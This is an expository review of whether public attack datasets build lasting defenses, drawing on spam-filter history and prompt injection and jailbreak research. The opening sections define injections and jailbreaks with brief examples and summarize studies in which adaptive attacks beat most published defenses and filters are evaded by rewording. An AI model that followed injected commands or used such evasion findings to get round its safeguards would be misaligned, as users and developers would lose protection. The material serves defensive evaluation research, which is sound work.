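# Do public attack datasets build lasting defenses or feed an arms race? Evidence from spam, web spam, prompt injection and jailbreaks

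## What public attack datasets are, and how to tell whether a defense lasts

A public attack dataset is a collection of real or constructed attacks that researchers publish so that others can build and test defenses. The attacks may be spam emails or text that makes an AI language model misbehave. The practice is older than such models. The makers of the SpamAssassin spam filter released a collection of emails in 2002. The collections have since grown large. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged twenty public datasets into a single file of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, under a license that lets anyone copy it.

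Attackers can use public attack datasets too. The data that trains a filter also shows them which tricks the filter's makers have seen and, by omission, which they haven't. When Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) released 3,900 timestamped attacks on chatbots in *JailbreaksOverTime*, they argued that the benefit to defenders significantly outweighed the risk of documenting techniques that were already public. Their argument predicts that defenders will gain something and that attackers will gain little because they already had the material. Either prediction could be wrong for a given dataset, and checking them requires defining some terms.

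### Spam, injections and jailbreaks

Spam is unwanted bulk email, such as an advertisement for counterfeit pills. Ham is legitimate mail, such as a colleague's meeting invitation. A filter makes a false negative when it lets an attack through (the pill advertisement lands in the inbox) and a false positive when it blocks a harmless message (the invitation lands in the spam folder). Attackers can profit from both. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a user who loses enough good mail is likely to switch the filter off, and then sees all the spam. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, since a filter that blocked every message would catch every attack.

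A prompt injection is text that makes a language model override the instructions of its user or of the application it runs in, such as a message that makes a translation tool write computer code. The injection is indirect when it arrives in data that the model reads, for example in an email that makes an assistant forward the inbox to a stranger. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, such as a role-play that elicits instructions for a weapon. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes a similar distinction in its glossary, where an injection exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, and a jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around restrictions on output.

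Prompt injections and jailbreaks overlap, but neither category contains the other. In an example from Damianakis and Psounis, an attacker forces a support bot to recommend a competitor, which breaks the application's rules without affecting the model's safety training. A jailbreak sent to a bare model has no application instructions to override. Dataset labels often blur this distinction. One HackAPrompt author later admitted on the website Learn Prompting that he had made up his definition of the terms for that 2023 study of attacks on language models, and had got it wrong. Damianakis and Psounis were collecting injections, but found that 20 of the 24 templates they had taken from one agent-safety benchmark were jailbreaks.

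The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which an attack achieves its goal, and the choice between attempts and tasks can change the number greatly. In two public prompt injection contests, including LLMail-Inject, where contestants attacked an email assistant, about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded, which is a rate per attempt. If an attacker had 100 independent attempts at one task, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts attempts or tasks.

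A static attack is written beforehand and replayed unchanged against a defense, as when a tester runs last year's public jailbreaks against this year's model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for a specific defense or revises it by trial against that defense. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes adaptive attacks by spammers, who opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter.

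Adversarial training means training a model on attacks to make it resist them. For example, a developer might reward an email assistant for summarizing a message without obeying a command planted in it. NIST describes a form in which the trainer generates new attacks throughout training, stronger attacks produce a more resistant model, and the model usually loses some accuracy on clean data. Training once on a downloaded file is a weaker version because the attacks in the file don't change as the model learns.

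### Four uses of the same file

The most obvious use of an attack dataset is to train a defense. A shared dataset also lets people compare filters, whose scores can't be ranked if each was tested on a different mailbox. Researchers study the attacks to see how they work too, and Damianakis and Psounis built their merged corpus for this purpose. They found that attacks usually combine several techniques drawn from only a few underlying mechanisms, and that widely used benchmarks test only part of the range.

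The last use is to seed new attacks, by varying a known attack or splicing two together. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which later jailbreaks often reused and recombined the strategies of earlier ones. Seeding also helps defenders, whose red teams (testers who play the attacker) need starting material too. *AutoPI* (2026), for instance, measures the coverage of its automated attack generator against the techniques in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy.

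A dataset probably goes out of date faster for some of these uses than for others. A corpus too old to train a working filter may still show which of two learning methods is better, or teach a newcomer the basic tricks. So the claim that a dataset is out of date is incomplete unless it specifies the use.

### Three tests of durability

Researchers usually check a filter with a held-out test. They shuffle the dataset, train on most of it and measure performance on the remainder. This guards against a filter that has merely memorized its examples. It can't show that the filter is durable, which here means that it still works in three conditions: against attacks that appear after the training data, against an attacker who knows the defense, and against attack families absent from the data. (An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same trick in different words.)

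An invented example shows how much a filter's results can differ from one test to another. Developers collect 10,000 prompt injections and 10,000 harmless emails, set aside a random fifth for testing, and train a filter on the rest. Nearly all the injections contain a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions, so the filter learns the vocabulary of such commands. On the fifth set aside, it catches 1,980 of 2,000 attacks and blocks only 10 of 2,000 harmless emails. The developers then try the unchanged filter elsewhere.

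| Test | Attacks faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out test | 2,000 from the same collection | 1% missed |
| Later attacks | 1,000 gathered a year on | 30% missed |
| Informed attacker | 100 tasks, up to 20 rewordings each | 91% of tasks lost |
| Absent family | 500 requests disguised as routine business prose | 90% missed |

The later attacks use the same trick, but the usual wording has changed. The informed attacker knows which words to avoid, and one rewording in nine gets past the filter. In twenty tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (8/9)<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.91. The disguised requests contain no blunt command, so the filter has almost nothing to detect. The original 1% was a correct measurement of performance on more attacks from the same collection.

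Published results show the same pattern with real data, though less neatly.

Piet and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of how a defense performs against later attacks. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their data and didn't update it, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They assumed that attackers were unaware of the detector, so the rise reflects changes in the jailbreaks in circulation rather than attempts to beat this detector. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Detectors that start from the same data can therefore differ in how well they last, depending on whether they are retrained.

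Random shuffling hides this decay because it puts examples from the future into the training set. Malware researchers ran into this problem earlier. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) studied 259,230 Android apps from five years and found that well-known detectors could lose up to 50% of their reported performance under realistic conditions. Shuffling had inflated the reported performance, because training on one variant of a malware family can help a detector recognize later variants. Unrealistic proportions of malicious apps had also inflated it.

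The largest failures come from tests in which the attacker knows how the defense works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately used a large computing budget, following the security principle that a defense should survive an opponent who knows its design and has resources to spend. Their result shows that the defenses can be broken, but not that a criminal with a thin profit margin would pay to break them.

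He and colleagues report a smaller gap. Averaged over the defenses they tried on one small model, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. They ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40 of those, which they describe as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may account for some of the rise.

Some defenses do survive. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations guarding secrets against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary application code, which inspected each response before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a known secret fairly easily, but many harms are harder to recognize.

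Evidence on attack families absent from training is mixed. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. One detector scored 0.997 on an ordinary held-out test, but 0.912 when Fomin excluded each dataset from training in turn and tested on it. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well on the ordinary test by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. An excluded dataset may still contain attack families seen in training, so this method only approximates a test on absent families.

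*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) comes closer, because it withheld whole types of jailbreak from training. Detection stayed near perfect for types similar to those in the training data and dropped most for ethical appeals, the most distinctive strategy in the set. That helps explain an apparent counterexample, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training data. All four families aimed to extract an application's hidden instructions, and they may well have resembled one another. A good result on this test is stronger evidence when the withheld families differ more from those used in training.

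Adding more attacks to a dataset does not necessarily make it cover more kinds of attack. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that automated attackers rewarded for succeeding often or for varying their wording still converged on a few strategies, which probably limits what a model can learn from training against their attacks.

### Arms races and lasting benefit

In an arms race, each side responds to the other's improvements, so advantages fade and the effort has to be repeated. *Arms races between and within species*, by Dawkins and Krebs, describes this pattern in predators and prey, where an adaptation on one side changes the selection pressure on the other. One lineage may drive the other to extinction, one or both may settle at an optimum, or the two may cycle indefinitely. The term therefore describes how the two sides interact but doesn't specify how much damage results.

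Suppose a new filter cuts the spam reaching an inbox from ten messages a day to four, and spammers adapt until seven get through. The next update cuts the number to three, and spammers raise it to five. Each gain has partly faded and both sides have to keep working, but the inbox now gets half as much spam as it did at the start.

Goodman and colleagues put spam at about 10% of all email in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007, a rise from about 11 to 400 spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones. A filter in 2007 therefore had to stop about 97% of spam just to keep a user's exposure at the level of unfiltered mail in 1998. Goodman and colleagues report that only a small fraction of spam reached users, for whom it had stabilized as an annoyance. But spammers kept adapting. At Hotmail, they adapted within a week of deployment to some techniques that had worked well on historical mail, and the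 service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message so that its filters could keep up.

So the harm that gets through should be measured separately from the resources used to limit it. The fact that spam was contained also doesn't prove that public corpora were responsible. Hotmail's volunteers, for example, labeled their own mail, which is private data.

Evaluating a public attack dataset means answering four questions. The first is who used the data. Download counts are weak evidence of use, and a developer's statement that it trained or tested a product on the data is much better. The second is what defenders gained, measured by the attacks they stopped and the legitimate messages they blocked by mistake. The third is how long the gain lasted against later attacks, informed attackers and unfamiliar families of attack, and how much upkeep it needed. The fourth, what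 attackers gained, is the hardest to answer because attackers seldom publish their methods, and a resemblance between a real attack and a dataset entry proves little by itself. For example, many of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues released had first appeared on a public website where users voted for the ones that worked, so an attacker who later used one could have copied it from either place.

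## The first public spam collections, 2002–2007

On 9 October 2002 Justin Mason, one of SpamAssassin's developers, put some of his own email on the web for public download. In *fully-public corpus of mail available*, Mason (2002) explained that developers had trouble finding good mail to test filters on and had no common data for comparing them. An earlier public collection, Ling-Spam, lacked the header data that SpamAssassin relied on. Mason's small first release had 500 spam messages, 350 easy ham (legitimate) messages and 250 hard ham messages, which resembled spam in wording or formatting. To protect privacy, he included only public posts, newsletters, his own messages and mail whose senders knew he might publish it.

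### Three worries about a public corpus

In a reply headed *Re: fully-public corpus of mail available*, Daniel Quinlan (2002), who also worked on SpamAssassin, listed three caveats in descending order of concern. First, people who downloaded the corpus might report its messages, including the good ones, to shared spam databases such as Razor, and any filter that consulted those databases would give untrustworthy results on the corpus. Second, people might repeatedly submit the same messages to SpamAssassin, which tuned its rules on results from volunteers. Third, spammers could copy elements of the good messages to throw off filters. Quinlan wrote that this last problem didn't really worry him, and Mason replied the next day, "nah, me neither."

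Mason added that he had released the corpus mainly for academic testing, so that researchers could compare filters on known data. SpamAssassin's own developers would each have to keep their own collection. Quinlan thought this was no great burden, since a serious developer could gather 10,000 to 50,000 messages without much work. So neither man expected the public file to train a working filter. (Surviving copies of the exchange carry the substitute hostname that Mason used to disguise addresses in the corpus, so he probably added the debate to the collection as ham.)

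The corpus grew to 6,047 messages, about 31% of them spam. In the notes distributed with it, SpamAssassin (2002) warns users not to rely on shared databases when testing, as Quinlan had suggested. The notes also report that some developers fed the corpus into live mail systems, which sent bounce messages to Mason's acquaintances, a harm neither man had predicted.

Quinlan's third worry came true within weeks, though not through the corpus. Baxter (2002), in *Introducing myself*, replied to a report of spam that got past SpamBayes, another open-source filter. The spammer had disguised the messages as replies to the recipients' own mailing-list posts and quoted those posts in full, so the messages contained many words that the filter associated with good mail. Peters (2003), in *full o' spaces*, guessed that the spammer had dropped the trick because targeting adds expense. Cormack (2006), in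 *Email Spam Filtering*, likewise argues that sending more spam is usually more profitable than choosing recipients. A victim's own posts were also a better source of good words than Mason's mail, and they were just as public. There is no evidence that any spammer used the corpus, although a spammer who did would have had no reason to announce it.

### How the TREC Spam Track tested filters

Mason's corpus gave researchers common data, but Lynam (2009) complains in *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement* that it was too small for reliable statistics, mixed several people's mail and had no real chronological order. Thomas Lynam and Gordon Cormack, both at the University of Waterloo, founded the Spam Track to provide a better test. It ran from 2005 to 2007 at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event where NIST hosts standardized tests of search technology.

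In the test, a program gives the filter the messages in the corpus one at a time, oldest first. For each message, the filter returns a verdict, spam or ham, and a score for how spam-like the message is. The program records both, then gives the filter the true label, which the filter can learn from before the next message arrives. The filter therefore never trains on mail from the future, as it could if the messages were shuffled randomly. It also has no network access, so that anyone can repeat the test exactly.

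The score is there because verdicts alone can mislead. In 2005 the open-source filter Bogofilter blocked only 0.01% of the ham in the public corpus but missed 10.47% of the spam. One version of another filter, CRM114, blocked 2.56% of the ham but missed only 0.15% of the spam. Most of the difference comes from where each filter set its threshold. With the scores, testers can move the threshold and see every trade-off a filter could have made. TREC summarized these trade-offs as 1 minus the AUC, which is in effect the share of spam–ham pairs that a filter puts in the wrong order. By this measure the two filters were almost the same, at 0.048% for Bogofilter and 0.042% for the CRM114 version.

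To label the messages accurately, Cormack and Lynam started from a rough set of labels, ran several filters, and had a person re-examine every message on which a filter disagreed with the label. They repeated this until there were no more corrections. In the mailbox of one volunteer, whom they call Mr. X, they found 421 spam messages that were still marked as ham after X's own feedback. Cormack and Lynam report in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* that leaving those errors in would have inflated the best filters' false positive rates more than tenfold, because spam that the filters correctly caught would have counted as false positives.

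The track produced four public corpora:

| Corpus | Ham | Spam | Total | Source of the mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39,399 | 52,790 | 92,189 | Enron employees' email, plus spam from a public archive |
| 2006, English | 12,910 | 24,912 | 37,822 | Messages found on the web, plus newly collected spam |
| 2006, Chinese | 21,766 | 42,854 | 64,620 | A mailing list, plus spam sent to a decoy address |
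| 2007 | 25,220 | 50,199 | 75,419 | All mail delivered to one server over three months |

The 2005 corpus was possible only because US energy regulators had published the email of about 150 Enron employees while investigating the company. That mail dated from 2001 and 2002 and contained little spam, so Cormack and Lynam added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005. They rewrote names, addresses and dates so that the spam seemed to have reached Enron's server at the time. They then searched for leftover clues, such as wrong uses of daylight saving time, and removed those they found. The University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus* offers the corpus as a free download to anyone who accepts a usage agreement, which forbids disclosures that would spoil it as a test.

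### Public mail beside private mail

Cormack and Lynam tested spam filters on both forged and real mailboxes, because few people will publish their real mail and a forged mailbox might be a poor substitute. Participants ran their filters on the public, forged corpus themselves. They also submitted the software, which the owners of three private mailboxes ran on their own mail. The 2005 tests covered 53 filters and 318,482 messages in all.

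Cormack and Lynam found that public and private results differed no more than the private results differed from one another, although they had predicted large anomalies in the public results. Lynam's table of 46 filters supports this for rankings. The public ranking has a rank correlation of 0.72, 0.78 and 0.86 with the three private ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. The private rankings correlate with each other at 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75. The public corpus was about as good as another person's real mailbox, and usually better, for predicting which filters would do best on a stranger's mail. There were exceptions, such as an IBM filter that came 8th on the public corpus and 35th on Mr. X's mail, perhaps partly because a bug made it fail on every message over 100 KB.

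The error rates carried over much less well. The table shows the share of spam that four filters missed in 2005 at a threshold that blocked one legitimate message in a thousand.

| Filter | Public corpus | Mr. X | S.B. | T.M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression filter (Jozef Stefan Institute) | 1.8% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| SpamAssassin, learning component only | 2.6% | 6.2% | 19.9% | 15.6% |
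| SpamProbe | 2.8% | 15.5% | 28.8% | 12.0% |
| Bogofilter | 3.4% | 3.9% | 31.0% | 19.9% |

The compression filter, the best overall, missed five to seven times as much spam in the private mailboxes as in the public corpus. Nine of the ten best filters missed more spam in every private mailbox than in the public corpus, probably because the public ham and spam came from different places. Even with the clues removed, Enron business mail may be easier to tell from bulk advertising than one person's newsletters and receipts are. Two decades later, Fomin found a similar problem in prompt datasets, where detectors could do well by recognizing the source of a prompt.

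The 2006 results were less lopsided. The leading filter, OSBF-Lua, had a ranking error of 0.054% on the English public corpus, between its 0.036% and 0.130% on the two private mailboxes. Its error on the Chinese corpus was 0.0035%. In *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack calls the Chinese corpus much easier than the others. Its builders had removed structural features found only in ham or only in spam, but the ham still came from a mailing list and the spam from a decoy address.

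A much larger gap appeared in 2008, when another conference, CEAS, ran a challenge based on TREC's methods. Lynam reports that one compression filter had a ranking error of 0.023% on the challenge's public mail and 6.77% on private mail from a service provider. The private labels reproduced real users' feedback, which was sometimes late, missing or wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from harder mail and how much from bad labels. A deployed filter has to cope with both.

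### Better methods, and who used them

Compression filters did unexpectedly well in 2005. A compression filter keeps one statistical model of spam and one of ham, and classifies each message by which model would compress it into fewer bits. Because it models characters instead of whole words, a deliberately misspelled word still closely resembles the original. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) also found that the common open-source filters did well, but not nearly as well, or as badly, as other reports had suggested. Correcting such reports helped defenders and was why Mason had wanted a shared corpus.

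New methods overtook the compression filter. In *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2007) gives a slight edge to OSBF-Lua, which uses pairs of nearby words as evidence. Later researchers got better results by training standard machine-learning methods on overlapping four-character fragments of each message. On the 2005 public corpus, Lynam lists ranking errors of 0.059% for SpamAssassin's learning component, 0.019% for the original compression filter and 0.008% for a support vector machine, a method that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Combining the outputs of many filters reduced the error slightly further, to 0.007%.

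Those last figures somewhat overstate how well the newer filters did, because TREC gave participants the 2005 corpus as practice material in 2006, and later designers could tune their filters to it. Results on new mail are better evidence. Cormack found in 2006 that both the best and the median filter had improved, and that the new mail was no harder to filter than the old, although one volunteer's spam had tripled in a year. He concluded that spammers had not defeated filters.

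However, the filters in these tests kept learning, while SpamAssassin's fixed rules lost ground to new spam within months. Even a learning filter needed labels quickly. When TREC held back each true label for several hundred messages, as happens when people read their mail in batches, OSBF-Lua's ranking error on the English corpus tripled, from 0.054% to 0.167%. In 2007 the organizers made the test harder by supplying labels for only the first 10,000 messages in one version and only for a single recipient's mail in another (Cormack and Lynam, 2007, *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*). The public corpora therefore helped researchers find learning methods that could keep up with spam, but the methods still needed fresh labels from elsewhere.

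It is less clear whether filters in everyday use adopted the winning methods. OSBF-Lua was open source, so anyone could have installed it, and IBM and Mitsubishi both entered their own filters. Lynam says the shared tests, data and tools arguably caused the improvement in filtering after 2004. He co-founded the track, and his evidence consists of laboratory scores, which support only an inference about the filters used on most inboxes.

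### What old spam can still measure

SpamAssassin's developers set the filter's rule scores using mail from contributors, whom they ask to avoid spam older than six months and legitimate mail older than eighteen. In an earlier version of this policy, they warned that old spam uses different tricks and terminology, which would make the filter less accurate on live mail. Within a year of its release, the spam in the project's own public corpus was too old to use under the six-month limit.

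Some of the decay comes from changes to the websites that the messages link to. In January 2006 a user told Mason that 41 good messages in the corpus now triggered a blocklist because they contained the address of one website, whose domain had apparently changed hands. A filter that looked up links would have classified these messages using the domain's reputation in 2006, not its reputation when they were sent.

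The corpus was an unreliable guide to accuracy even when it was new. In 2004, Sam Holden trained and tested fourteen filters on the SpamAssassin corpus, and then on a month of his own email. In Lynam's recalculation of the results, the SpamAssassin filter missed 3.9% of the spam in the corpus and 50.6% of the spam in Holden's mail. CRM114 missed less spam in Holden's mail than in the corpus, 0.5% against 3.1%, but the share of ham it blocked rose from 1.2% to 18.5%. Holden's month contained only 146 ham messages, so the ham figures are rough, and some filters may have had too little good mail to learn from. The two collections held different mixes of mail, and age can't explain much of a gap that opened within two years.

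A classifier trained on these files in 2026 learns from spam that is roughly 19 to 24 years old. A score near 100% on a held-out test would show only that it can separate the spam of the 2000s from Enron memos or technical mailing lists. Tests of large language models on these files have a further problem, because the messages have been on the open web for about two decades and a model's training data may well include them and their labels. The files remain useful for comparing learning methods if the messages stay in time order and none of the methods has already been trained on them.

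## Old spam filters tested on later spam

Running an old spam filter on later mail shows how much of what its makers knew about spam at its release still applies. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) did this in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, which they date from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2,223,353 messages from the Spam Archive, a public collection that Bruce Guenter had been gathering at decoy addresses since 1998.

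SpamAssassin has hundreds of rules, each of which looks for one trait, such as a misspelling of "Viagra". Each rule has a score, and SpamAssassin marks a message as spam if the scores of the rules it matches add up to more than a threshold, usually 5. Calais Guerra and colleagues switched off the rules that consult blacklists, because they couldn't always recover what a blacklist had contained in earlier years. That left the rules about a message's wording and structure, which SpamAssassin's developers replaced quickly. Of the 655 rules in the 2002 release, 347 were gone by the next release in the study, nine months later.

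### Six releases and twelve years of spam

Calais Guerra and colleagues first counted how many of the new rules in each release matched an average message. The count peaked in the year of release and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which had barely had time to age. The count fell more slowly for the 2002 rules than for the others. This may be partly because there was no earlier release to compare them with, so all 655 counted as new, including any that had already proved durable.

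They then compared the six full rule sets to see which matched each message most often. Apart from the 2002 release, which had no older release to be compared with, every release did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, dated January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of 2006 spam but less than 30% of 2007 spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that developers write rules for spam they have already seen, and that spammers start to drop the targeted tactics as soon as the rules appear.

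Older tactics remained in use, however. In early 2010 the newest release was the best match for 60% of spam, but release 3.2.0 was still the best match for more than 15%. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were using old mailing software or still believed the old tricks worked. A filter therefore faces spammers using both old and new tactics, and a developer who deletes old rules to make room for new ones may let old spam back in.

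The fall from 65% to under 30% is in how often the release ranked first, not in its detection rate. A release can rank below another on a message and still catch it. On the spam of 2007, release 3.2.0 was also compared with the 2009 release, whose developers had two more years of spam to learn from.

Another part of the study allows a rough estimate of detection. Calais Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases scored them above the threshold. Weighting each group's results by its size gives these approximate rates for the whole archive:

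| Release | Year | Share of all archived spam above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | 2002 | 30% |
| 2.6.4 | 2003 | 39% |
| 3.0.0 | 2004 | 35% |
| 3.1.0 | 2005 | 44% |
| 3.2.0 | 2007 | 80% |
| 3.3.0 | 2009 | 87% |

Release 3.2.0 caught almost all the spam in two groups, which still made up about 70% of spam in early 2010. If its catch rates within those groups held steady, it was still flagging roughly 70% of spam three years after it came out, without blacklists or any update. The 2005 release would have flagged only about 30%, but most of what it missed belonged to a kind of spam that had become common around 2004, so much of its weakness was there from the start. The archive contains no legitimate mail, so these figures don't show how much of it the filters would have blocked.

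The drop between 2006 and 2007 may also be partly due to how Guenter collected the spam. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) studied the same archive up to 2013 and found a spike in 2006. It reports Guenter's explanation that one decoy accepted mail for any name at its domain and received growing amounts of spam, mostly duplicates, until he disabled it. If that decoy attracted an unusual mix of spam, disabling it caused some of the change that looks like adaptation by spammers. A rise in spam that put its text in pictures is a weaker explanation. The security company Kaspersky called 2006 the year of graphical spam, but Wang and colleagues found images attached to less than 5% of the archive's spam throughout.

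### Techniques that die out and techniques that persist

An average across hundreds of rules hides large differences between them. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb of Georgia Tech tracked individual spam techniques and borrowed two terms from biology to describe them. A technique goes extinct if its share of spam falls to zero or nearly zero during the study. It co-exists with filters if spammers keep using it until the end of the study even though filters detect it.

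Their example of decline was the use of HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to disguise words. A spammer might insert an invisible comment in the middle of "free", so that the word looks whole to the reader but a simple filter processes it as two fragments. This disguise became more common in 2003 and then slowly declined. By contrast, Calais Guerra and colleagues found that the use of illegal characters in subject lines dipped after SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003, then rose above its earlier level, and dropped only after 2008.

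Calais Guerra and colleagues repeated the comparison for many more rules. The table shows some of the largest changes they found, as the share of all spam that matched each rule before and after the release that introduced it.

| Trait | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty imitation of an Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| HTML with no plain-text version | 28% | 18% |
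| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 2% | 9% |

They list the first three as extinct, although the third still appeared in almost a fifth of spam. Five of the ten persistent traits they list concern the name the sending computer gives when it connects to the receiving one. Spammers were increasingly sending through infected home computers, which can often be identified by that name. A spammer can easily stop writing in capitals, but replacing a network of infected machines, or the software that runs on them, is hard. How hard each trait is to change probably explains much of the difference between the two lists.

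Irwin and Friedman (2008) replicated Pu and Webb's study in *Spam Construction Trends*, using 169,274 messages that reached a personal mail server and a network of South African schools between 2003 and 2007. Pu and Webb had not published how they sorted techniques, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own procedure. They added up each rule's month-to-month changes and classed the most erratic rules as complex. They scored the remaining rules on how steadily each matched spam, giving later months more weight, and classed the high scorers as co-existent and the rest as extinct.

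| Outcome | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existent | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half of all rules went extinct, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Irwin and Friedman's procedure also counts a rule as extinct if it hardly ever matched anything, and a rule that matched nothing in the final month could not count as co-existent. They had only about 3,400 messages a month, against nearly 39,000 for Pu and Webb, so a rare technique could be missing from a month by chance. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which kept only about half of the older version's rules. Irwin and Friedman say that these differences severely limit the comparison. Their replication supports the claim that some techniques fade while others last, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for either.

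### Why spam could also look stable

Terry Sullivan had come to nearly the opposite conclusion a few years earlier. In the Anti-Spam Research Group (ASRG) bulletin *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), he reported testing the common belief that spam is volatile on about 2,500 spam messages spanning two and a half years. He found that spam changed "*very* slowly", with occasional bursts of faster change.

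Sullivan recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched, then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few composite ones that preserve as much of the variation between messages as possible. The composite that accounted for 70% of the variation did not change over time, but a second, which accounted for 16%, did.

Filters can still go out of date even if this is true. Suppose that pill advertisements, loan offers and chain letters differ greatly from one another, but each changes only slightly from year to year. Most of the variation is then between kinds of spam rather than between years. But if each kind loses the one or two traits that had pushed it over a filter's threshold, the filter will stop catching it. Thomas Juntunen (2004), who had supplied Sullivan's spam, agreed with a SpamBayes developer who doubted that the two composites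 would catch much spam. He said his point was only that tactics changed more slowly than people assumed.

The sample was also narrow, since it came from one person's mail. Juntunen had processed it with a version of SpamAssassin from the end of the period, which could detect only tricks its developers already knew. A new trick without a rule would not have shown up as a change.

Filters that learn from examples allow a more direct test, because a researcher can train one on old mail and measure its errors on new mail. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) did this with two people's private mailboxes. In one, the ranking error (the share of pairs of spam and legitimate messages ranked in the wrong order) was 0.02% when the training mail was a month old, and 0.1% to 0.2% when it was six or seven months old. In the other, the error rose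 from about 0.015% to 0.025% over about ten months, which was less than the measurement uncertainty. They concluded that old training data does make a filter worse, but that the widespread belief that filters must be trained on recent mail isn't always right.

Combining old mail of one class with new mail of the other caused a larger problem. With old legitimate mail and new spam, the filter blocked a rapidly growing share of legitimate mail because it had learned to recognize new messages rather than spam. Dates, server names and software versions revealed which messages were new. After Martins da Cruz and Cormack removed these clues from the first mailbox, old spam with fresh legitimate mail worked nearly as well as fresh samples of both. In the second mailbox, the same combination was slightly worse than old samples of both for much of the period. An old public spam file may therefore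 stay useful for some months to someone who has recent legitimate mail to combine with it, provided the two don't differ in ways unrelated to whether a message is spam.

That condition is hard to meet over longer periods. Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained classifiers on single years of the Spam Archive and tested them on the other years up to 2016. The classifier for 2000 quickly lost accuracy after 2001, while those for 2005, 2010 and 2015 remained accurate throughout. But all the legitimate mail came from Enron and dated from around 2000 and 2001. In the model trained on every year, the names "dave" and "daren" counted as signs of good mail, and modern character encodings counted as signs of spam. The later classifiers may have stayed accurate only because they recognized Enron's mail.

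### Did spammers react to the published rules?

Anyone could download SpamAssassin, so spammers had access to its rules as well as to public spam collections. If the rules lost value because spammers read them, the cause was publishing the defense, not the attacks. The tests on old releases can't show whether spammers learned from the rules, learned from the spam collections, or would have moved away from the old techniques anyway.

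Calais Guerra and colleagues report that HTML disguises in spam began to decline at the end of 2003. They found that SpamAssassin's rules against these disguises first appeared in 2004, and took this as support for the idea that detection had driven spammers away. But the 2004 release came too late to have started the decline, although other filters may have. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that one HTML trick, replacing letters with numeric codes, fell from 5% of spam at Hotmail in 2003 to nothing in 2004, soon after Hotmail and others began to detect it. Splitting words with comments or tags, which was harder to detect, rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. This is better evidence of adaptation, because the two tricks had the same purpose and spammers kept the one that worked. Hotmail had learned about both from its own mail.

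There is also a selection effect, because developers write rules for techniques that are already common. A technique at its most popular is more likely to decline than to rise further, even without a rule. Advertising styles change for many reasons, and a large spammer may retire. To isolate the effect of a rule, a researcher would need to compare techniques that developers wrote rules for with equally popular techniques that had no rule.

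*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (Mason, 2005) followed one rule, which recognized an odd format in the line that separates the parts of a message and matched 17% of the SpamAssassin project's spam. The rule became public in the project's source code in May 2004 and went out in a release that September. It caught a steady share of spam for the first four months, slightly less after the release, and still a good portion in May 2005. Mason picked the rule to show that a successful one could last, so it isn't typical. He suspected it lasted because many spammers used pirated software they could not update, and because SpamAssassin was a small target compared with a provider such as AOL.

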